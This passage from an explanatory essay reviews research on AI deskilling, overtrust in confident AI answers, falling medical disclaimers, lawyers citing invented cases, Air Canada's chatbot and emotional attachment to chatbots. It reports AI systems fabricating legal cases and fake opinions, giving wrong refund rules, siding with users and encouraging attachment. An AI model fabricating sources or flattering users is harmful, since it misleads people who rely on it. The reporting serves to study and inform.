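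The study's main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each inspection took. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

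The fall in the unaided rate may be part of a general decline, because even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than the unaided rate before the AI arrived. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 0.06 per examination. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats the Polish result as an early signal.

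A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

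| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may be a temporary lapse of attention that ends once doctors stop using AI. The studies also counted different things, since the Norwegian measure excludes small polyps.

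The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some harm. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

### Trials that took the AI away

Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from changes in caseload or practice. Most involve people who are still learning, so they mainly show whether AI stops a skill from forming.

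*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested this in school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints rather than direct answers (Knowledge at Wharton).

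*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that GPT Base improved students' performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

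A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both products were helping. However, the trial took place in one school. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in more than one way, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from withholding answers and how much from the teachers' input.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among working programmers. In the study, 52 people attempted two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone could search the web. They all then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% gap. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

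The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and fixing errors, which programmers need to check an AI's code. Programmers without AI may have done better because they got more practice. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks and had to solve them, while the typical AI user ran into only one.

Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

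| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
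| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything to it, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups were very small, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The exercise took about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job, so they had less reason to learn it than they would at work.

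The pilot studies also showed that it can be hard to stop people from using AI. In two of them, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

### Giving up sooner

People who lose access to AI may also try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In each, one group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

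| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group and control | Skipped: AI group and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The effect reported in the original fractions experiment is too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. As a result, they excluded 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before the AI became available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

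The harm in that experiment was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. All the groups had similar scores beforehand, which makes prior ability a less likely explanation, but people again chose how to use the AI.

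Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the loss of persistence. Fast answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. People who rarely work alone may also fail to learn what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either reason. A simpler explanation is that the control group had just practised eleven or twelve fraction problems and the AI group had not.

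Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use. Participants received the same pay however they performed, and some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the tool.

### When relying on AI is worth it

Losing a skill matters most when the user will need it to work without the AI or to check the AI's work. Many adults can safely leave fractions to a calculator, but a pupil who never learns them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, a programmer who can't debug can't supervise a coding agent well. Nadia didn't need to stay good at drafting letters, but she needed to know which facts determine a notice period.

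Users also lose out when they rely too little on a good product. Suppose the product in the worked example really does make only one error in 1,000 outputs. Checking all 1,000 would take 2,000 minutes and save 500, so a user who checked every output would waste a net 25 hours.

The benefits can also matter much more than saved time. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, though they suspect that part of that gain comes from doctors performing worse without AI. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9% before, but the experienced doctors did not improve. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been reluctant to use the system properly, and report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

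## Why do people treat AI output as expert judgement?

Nadia took weeks to stop checking her letters, but she accepted the wrong notice period the first time she read it. She had never asked the chatbot about tenancy law before, so she judged the answer by its exact figure, confident tone and legal-sounding reasons.

With people, those signs are worth something. Most people who can write a good paragraph about notice periods have studied them, and someone who is guessing often sounds like it. A language model's wrong answers can read just as well as its right ones. Bayes' rule shows how much that matters:

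odds that a confident answer is right = odds beforehand × (share of right answers that sound confident ÷ share of wrong answers that sound confident)

In an invented example, a human adviser and a chatbot are each right half the time. The adviser sounds confident in 80% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones, so her confident answers are right 80% of the time. The chatbot sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, so its confident answers are right only about 51% of the time. A user who gives the chatbot's confident tone as much weight as a person's will trust it far too much.

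### Confident wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), tested how well 301 adults in the United States could judge an answer from its text. For each question, the researchers extracted the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Participants saw only the answer and an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

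In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities put the right answer first 75 to 78% of the time, so the models' wording left out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

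The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied wording and length separately. Participants trusted an answer less if it began "I am not sure" and more if it began "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra words made them no better at spotting errors. With GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34.

When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can look elsewhere, which these participants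 could not do.

The researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Today's models are right much more often on questions like these, so people have less room to overestimate them, but the remaining errors are also harder to suspect.

### Medical answers and missing warnings

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) found overtrust that length does not explain. The researchers took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer health questions, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them. Four doctors rated GPT-3's answers. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy, which meant that most of the doctors' ratings for those answers were "maybe" or worse.

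In one experiment, 96 members of the public read ten questions, each with an answer from a doctor or from GPT-3. The researchers did not say which answers came from which.

| Readers' average rating | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
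| Understood the answer (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors' answers on validity and trust, and the small differences could be due to chance. The difference in how well readers understood the answers was too large to be due to chance. All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so clear writing is a more likely reason for GPT-3's good ratings than length. Some of the doctors had written hurriedly, with typing errors and abbreviations.

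One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it. GPT-3 replied in one fluent sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical training has little besides that fluency by which to judge the answer.

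The readers only imagined being the patient, and an answer could count as low accuracy because doctors doubted it, even if none had called it wrong. Still, the readers were about as willing to follow advice that doctors doubted as advice that doctors had written.

A warning could counteract these impressions, but by 2025 models seldom gave one in answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, asking each model every question three times. It counted a disclaimer only if the answer said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor was not enough. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models,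 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimer rate varied widely by subject. It gave a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions, so the rate for medicines could hardly fall further. The researchers also sent their questions directly to the models, so the results leave out any notice that an app displays around the chat.

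Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images in 2025, depending on the type of image. The figures for text are more consistent. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so it does not show how often current models give disclaimers.

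More accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. This is partly reasonable, because people learn to ignore warnings when every correct answer carries one. The study did not test whether disclaimers change what readers do, but other evidence suggests that their effect is limited. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students about ChatGPT's weaknesses before they used it. Students checked its summaries more if they had heard that it often summarises academic sources inaccurately, but checking stayed low on mathematics problems. Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others said they were short of time.

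### Breadth, names and settings

The same experiment bears on whether users' trust in a chatbot spreads from one subject to another. Nadia's chatbot answers questions about bins, marriage, medication and tenancy law in the same assured voice. A letting agent asked about drug doses instead of boilers would soon hesitate, and her listener would know to ask someone else. There is little direct evidence that a chatbot's success in one subject makes users trust it in all the others, even if it seems plausible. The Boston students trusted ChatGPT to different degrees for different tasks, though some of their opinions came more from its reputation than from anything they had checked.

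Who an answer was credited to mostly made little difference in another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, in which 100 people read answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Readers did trust high-accuracy GPT-3 answers more when the label credited a doctor, but the label had no such effect on low-accuracy ones.

Some people trust advice more because it comes from AI. Scientific American describes a study in which participants classified images with advice that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the advice came from AI, people with a more positive attitude to AI did worse. Participants who believed it came from humans showed no such pattern.

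In a simulation of drone warfare, participants judged whether people in images were civilians or enemy fighters, and a robot gave random feedback. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, yet they changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. The robot was not a chatbot. Part of the effect may also come from being contradicted by anyone, since a second opinion from a person can shake confidence too.

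### Invented cases in court

Lawyers are the best-documented professional example, because courts publish their decisions and opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes. A model asked for legal precedents can produce a hallucination, a made-up statement presented as fact, such as a case that never took place.

The first prominent American example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two lawyers in a lawsuit against an airline filed a document that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. The fake decisions had the details of real precedents, including quotations, citations and the names of real judges. When the other side could not find the cases, the lawyers submitted apparent copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role". He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000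 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

One of the lawyers thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine", according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. He testified that he believed it "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". When he couldn't find a case elsewhere, he assumed ChatGPT had access to something he did not.

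*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database had 2,334 entries by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), more than three times the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported eleven months earlier.

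Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Punishments vary widely. Of the 587 lawyer entries, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a sum of money in 158. These sums, which include the other side's legal fees as well as fines, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had owned up at once.

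By the rule from the first section, these lawyers should nearly always have checked their cases. Suppose looking up a case takes five minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $25, and citing a fake one would cost her $3,000. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a fake is above about 0.8%, even before counting the harm to the client. The lawyer in *Mata* thought the chance was zero, so he did not weigh the risk at all.

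Other lawyers gave different reasons. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, from September 2025, draws on the explanations they gave to courts:

- Most often they blamed an assistant or another lawyer who had drafted the document. One in Indiana had three days to file, gave the job to a paralegal and did not review the draft carefully.
- Some trusted a familiar legal brand. A lawyer in Louisiana said that she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision without realising that it included AI-assisted research.
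- A lawyer in Washington, D.C. had used an AI product from LexisNexis, another legal research company, and had never had a problem with it, so he ignored its warning to double-check citations.

People facing punishment have reasons to choose a sympathetic story, and judges have disbelieved some of them. But the last explanation fits the pattern in the previous section, where users stop checking after a run of good results. Trust in legal brands is also understandable, because some companies had advertised their AI research tools as free of hallucinations. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn cites research by Stanford colleagues who found hallucinations in every AI legal research tool they tested, including some advertised this way.

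Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Lawyers at these firms have less help and less money for research databases. This does not show that they are more careless, because small firms also make up much of the profession and nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each kind of firm files.

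Ignorance of the risk that AI invents material explains less of this trust each year. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 21 fabricated quotations and serious misstatements. Writing for the court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) said ignorance of the risk was "certainly no longer" an excuse. Scientific American reports that two months later Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more in the next sentence.

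The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not think the total is high, all things considered. But some of the decline may be due to errors becoming harder to spot. Elrod notes that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases. To find one, a reader has to open the case and read it, whereas searching for a case's name is enough to discover that it doesn't exist.

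### A company's chatbot

A chatbot on a company's website gains authority from the company. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date of his ticket. He bought a ticket at the ordinary price, and staff later told him the airline did not allow claims after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case (Rivers, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

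The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the correct rule, according to an article on the legal website Mondaq, but Moffatt had not read the page. The tribunal still ruled in his favour. According to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the tribunal held that the airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, puts the damages at 650.88 Canadian dollars.

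It is unclear whether the chatbot used AI, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. But Moffatt had much better reason to trust the chatbot's answer than the lawyers in *Mata* had to trust theirs. An airline knows its own refund rules, a customer has no reason to think one part of its website is less reliable than another, and the airline could be made to pay for the mistake.

### When deference is justified

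Moffatt's case suggests that deferring to an adviser, human or machine, is justified when the adviser has a good record in this kind of task and access to the facts of the particular case, and when someone is answerable for the result.

The record has to come from the same kind of task, so Nadia's good experience with letters did not count. Access matters because an excellent general answer can be wrong for the person asking.

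Someone accountable for their work has a reason to catch mistakes and can be made to correct them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Accountability alone is not enough, though, since the lawyers in *Mata* were fully accountable for what they filed and still didn't check it.

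| | Record in this kind of task | Facts of this case | Someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Swedish breast screening | A large randomised trial | The mammogram | Radiologists and the screening programme |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Unknown to the customer | The airline's own rules | The airline |
| ChatGPT in *Mata* | None that the lawyers knew of | No database of cases | The lawyers, who did not check |
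| A chatbot judging an absent partner | None | One person's account | Nobody |

The test should be stricter when the stakes are higher. A tool that suggests what to have for dinner needs no track record, because a bad suggestion does little harm. Nobody is accountable for a pocket calculator's results, but its record is so good that this rarely matters.

The Swedish trial is an example of full justification for treating AI output as expert judgement. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading mammograms in about 106,000 women. In the ordinary method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

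Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though chance could account for that difference. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the person responsible for the decision could see the evidence.

That result justifies relying on that system when radiologists use it in that way. It does not cover a woman who uploads her mammogram to a general chatbot and asks what it means, the question Sharma and colleagues put to their models, because the chatbot is a different model and no radiologist sees the image.

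Now suppose that Nadia describes a quarrel and asks the chatbot whether her husband is a narcissist. No one has checked such verdicts against the truth, so the chatbot has no track record on them. It has only her account, and models tend to side with the user, as the second section showed. If she leaves him because of a mistaken verdict, nobody at the company will answer for it. Some users go further and treat the chatbot as an authority over their lives, which Anthropic's researchers call "authority projection".

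The chatbot can still help her by suggesting how her husband might see the quarrel or what she could ask him. If she says that he hits her, it can tell her where to find help, and she can seek it, without first judging his personality. The test rules out treating the chatbot's opinion of her husband, who is not part of the conversation, as a professional assessment.

### When the alternative is worse

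A sensible objection is that people should compare a chatbot with the advisers they can get. Few people can call a specialist late at night. The alternative may be a forum, a friend, or a doctor who has only seven minutes, and current models contain more medical and legal knowledge than most of these.

Shekar and colleagues' study supports the objection more than its title suggests. Six doctors who rated the answers without knowing who had written them found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors on HealthTap. Three other doctors, who did know, rated GPT-3's answers lower. GPT-3 is very weak by today's standards, so a current model would probably beat hurried answers on a website easily. Human advisers can also sound sure when they are wrong.

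The objection is right about the record, but it answers the questions of access and accountability less well. A model can know more than a professional and still give worse advice when it lacks facts about the user's case. As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot is right about notice periods 95% of the time when it has all the facts and 60% of the time when it doesn't, and that users supply all the facts in half of cases. It is then right 77.5% of the time overall. That makes it a better adviser than a friend who is right half the time, but a worse one than a solicitor who knows less law but always asks for the facts and is right 90% of the time.

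The right choice then depends on what is at stake. If a mistake would cost Nadia's agency £4,000, the solicitor's advantage of 12.5 percentage points is worth up to £500 to the agency. A tenant who cannot afford a solicitor is better off asking the chatbot than the friend, and can narrow the gap between the chatbot and a solicitor by asking the chatbot which facts would change its answer and then supplying them.

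The same reasoning applies to the 885 entries for people who represented themselves in American courts. Many of them could not afford a lawyer, as Pfefferkorn points out, so telling them to consult one is little help. A chatbot may well explain the law to them better than anyone else they could ask. They can also check for free, on sites such as CourtListener and Google Scholar, whether the cases it cites exist. This takes no legal training, though judging whether a case supports their argument often does.

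## How does emotional attachment form, and when does it harm?

Nadia began telling the chatbot about her marriage because nobody better was available, which is also why people without a solicitor ask it about the law. Her sister had small children and was often asleep by ten, while the chatbot answered at once, at any hour.

### How a bond forms

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people become attached to chatbots in large part because chatbots are always available. People often want comfort late at night, at work or straight after a quarrel, when their friends are asleep, busy or involved in the quarrel. Even when a friend is free, asking for help risks embarrassment or being a burden. People also often rate chatbots' replies to emotional messages as more supportive than replies from humans.

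A warm reply encourages the user to say more. Between people, closeness grows when one person confides something private and the other responds with care, and usually confides something in return. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compared chatbot conversations with what psychologists know about close relationships and found several shared features: the user and the chatbot influence each other, they talk often and about many things, and the user can feel supported. The chatbot has no private life to confide in return. But when a user has described her marriage, replies that draw on what she said suit her better than general ones, which gives her a reason to tell the chatbot more.

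Memory carries this over from one conversation to the next. Nadia doesn't have to explain again who her sister is or why they argued at Christmas, as she would to a new friend. *Discussion themes and emotional expressions on Chinese social media* found that memory and continuity were among the topics commenters on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu raised most often about AI companions.

The last step is a change in whom the user prefers to turn to. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence: a good experience with one source of comfort makes a person likelier to choose it next time, and less likely to choose another. A simple formula shows how it could work:

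value of turning to someone = chance they are free × comfort if they are − cost of asking

Suppose Nadia wants comfort at ten in the evening and can either ring her sister or ask a chatbot. On an invented ten-point scale, her sister would give 8 points of comfort but has only a 50% chance of being free, and Nadia subtracts 1 point because ringing might wake her. Ringing is therefore worth 3 points. Nadia expects only 2 points from the chatbot, which is always available and has no such drawback, so she rings her sister. Then one evening she asks the chatbot to help word a difficult email to her husband, and its reply comforts her more than she expected. She raises her estimate to 4 points, and from then on she chooses the chatbot at ten in the evening. She still rings her sister on Sunday afternoons, when her sister is certain to be free and ringing is worth at least 7 points.

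Nothing has gone wrong so far. But she learns more about the chatbot with every chat, and she learns about her sister only when she calls. If she stops calling for a couple of months, the next call will be awkward, and her sister will no longer know what has been happening. Once the difficulty of asking has risen to 3 and the comfort has fallen to 6, a Sunday call is worth only 3, which is less than the chatbot is worth.

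### Attachment by choice and by accident

Someone who downloads a companion app usually wants company, or is at least curious about it. They pick or design a character and know what kind of product they are using. People can also become attached to an ordinary assistant while using it for other tasks. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old American who started using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude named Theodore had exchanged declarations of love.

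Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about AI companions, which suggests that many of the forum's members started in a similar way. But these are people who did become attached, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how many users of ordinary assistants do. In Anthropic's figures, long-standing Claude users had slightly fewer personal conversations than newer ones, which suggests that most users don't become attached.

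Someone who wants to stop using a companion app can delete it and lose only the companion, but Nadia would still have to open her chatbot every morning to write letters. The difference also matters for research. People who seek out a companion app may well be lonelier than average already, so researchers who survey them can easily mistake loneliness that led people to the app for loneliness it caused.

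### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A randomised trial avoids that problem by assigning people at random to different ways of using the product. OpenAI ran one with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial alongside OpenAI's own analysis of how people use ChatGPT.

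The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study and received $100. Each participant got a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of daily topic:

- The version was text only, a voice with a professional and emotionally distant manner, or a voice with a more engaging manner than ChatGPT's default.
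- The topic was personal (for example, reflecting on a treasured memory), practical (learning to budget) or left to the participant.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (roughly, use that a person struggles to control). The condition people were randomly assigned to made no significant difference to any of the four.

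An earlier analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, adjusted for how long each person had used ChatGPT. It found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that people given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The adjustment weakens these comparisons because participants decided how long to chat after they knew their condition, and the condition may have influenced how long they chatted. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. Comparing people with similar usage can therefore mean comparing different kinds of people, which loses the main advantage of a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues no longer draw these conclusions in their revised paper.

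Outcomes did vary with how much people chose to use the chatbot. Most participants used it for little more than the required 140 minutes in total, but a few used it for far longer. The heaviest users ended the month with less contact with other people, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. The trial didn't assign them to heavy use, so it can't show whether heavy use caused these outcomes or followed from them. Both may also have a shared cause, such as a breakup that leads someone to chat more and see fewer people.

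The trial had other limits. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any jump in the first few days. With about 109 people in each condition, they could also have missed small effects. Still, the trial would probably have detected it if five minutes a day with a warm voice made most people much lonelier within a month.

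A further question in the same trial gave a clearer result. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues report how the answers changed:

| Daily topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Participant's choice | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
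| Practical | Little change | Little change |

Familiarity with ChatGPT alone doesn't explain this, since the people with practical topics also used it every day. Personal conversation seems to have made the difference, as path dependence would predict. Shi and colleagues conclude that ordinary exposure is enough to redirect people's choices. That conclusion is a little too strong for the group with personal topics, because they were told to talk about themselves every day, but the people who chose their own topics moved in the same direction.

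These answers are stated preferences, and the same trial found no significant effect of topic on how much contact participants had with other people. Four weeks may have been too short for the new preference to change anyone's habits, or confiding may be too small a part of most people's social lives to show up in a general measure of contact.

### A small group of heavy users

OpenAI's analysis of everyday use suggests why averages may reveal so little. Phang and colleagues compared people who had been among the 1,000 most active users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken mode, on at least one day with a random sample of its users. Automatic classifiers checked more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name, and no staff read the conversations.

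The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users whose chats were mainly in English. Most of them almost never showed any given sign of emotional use. The signs appeared regularly among the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Over the three months of the study, most users' rates stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose.

A low average can hide such a group. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. Among 100 equally active users, the average would be about 3% if 96 sought support in 1% of their interactions and the other four in half of theirs. On a product with a billion users, that 4% would be 40 million people.

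OpenAI also surveyed 4,076 users. Only a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend, even among heavy users, and those who did had conversations with more affection and more requests for support. The survey included only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. The analysis also could not show whether someone's emotional use rose because of the model's behavior or because of something in the person's life.

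### What over-reliance looks like in companion chats

Researchers can define over-reliance on AI answers as accepting wrong ones. Comfort can't be marked right or wrong in the same way, and any limit on how much is too much would be arbitrary. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines emotional over-reliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or "autonomy-reducing".

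The scheme also separates behaviour from harm. It lists 14 behaviours that may signal over-reliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, and 35 kinds of harm, such as lost confidence or withdrawal from other people. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the AI, so a user's misery about her job doesn't count just because she tells the chatbot about it.

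The researchers applied this scheme to conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier project. They removed transcripts that were purely role-play, which left 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five people labelled each transcript turn by turn.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one behaviour linked to over-reliance | 72 of 114 (63.2%) |
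| User turns with at least one such behaviour | 1,243 of 12,726 (9.8%) |
| Conversations with at least one observable harm | 12 of 114 (10.5%) |

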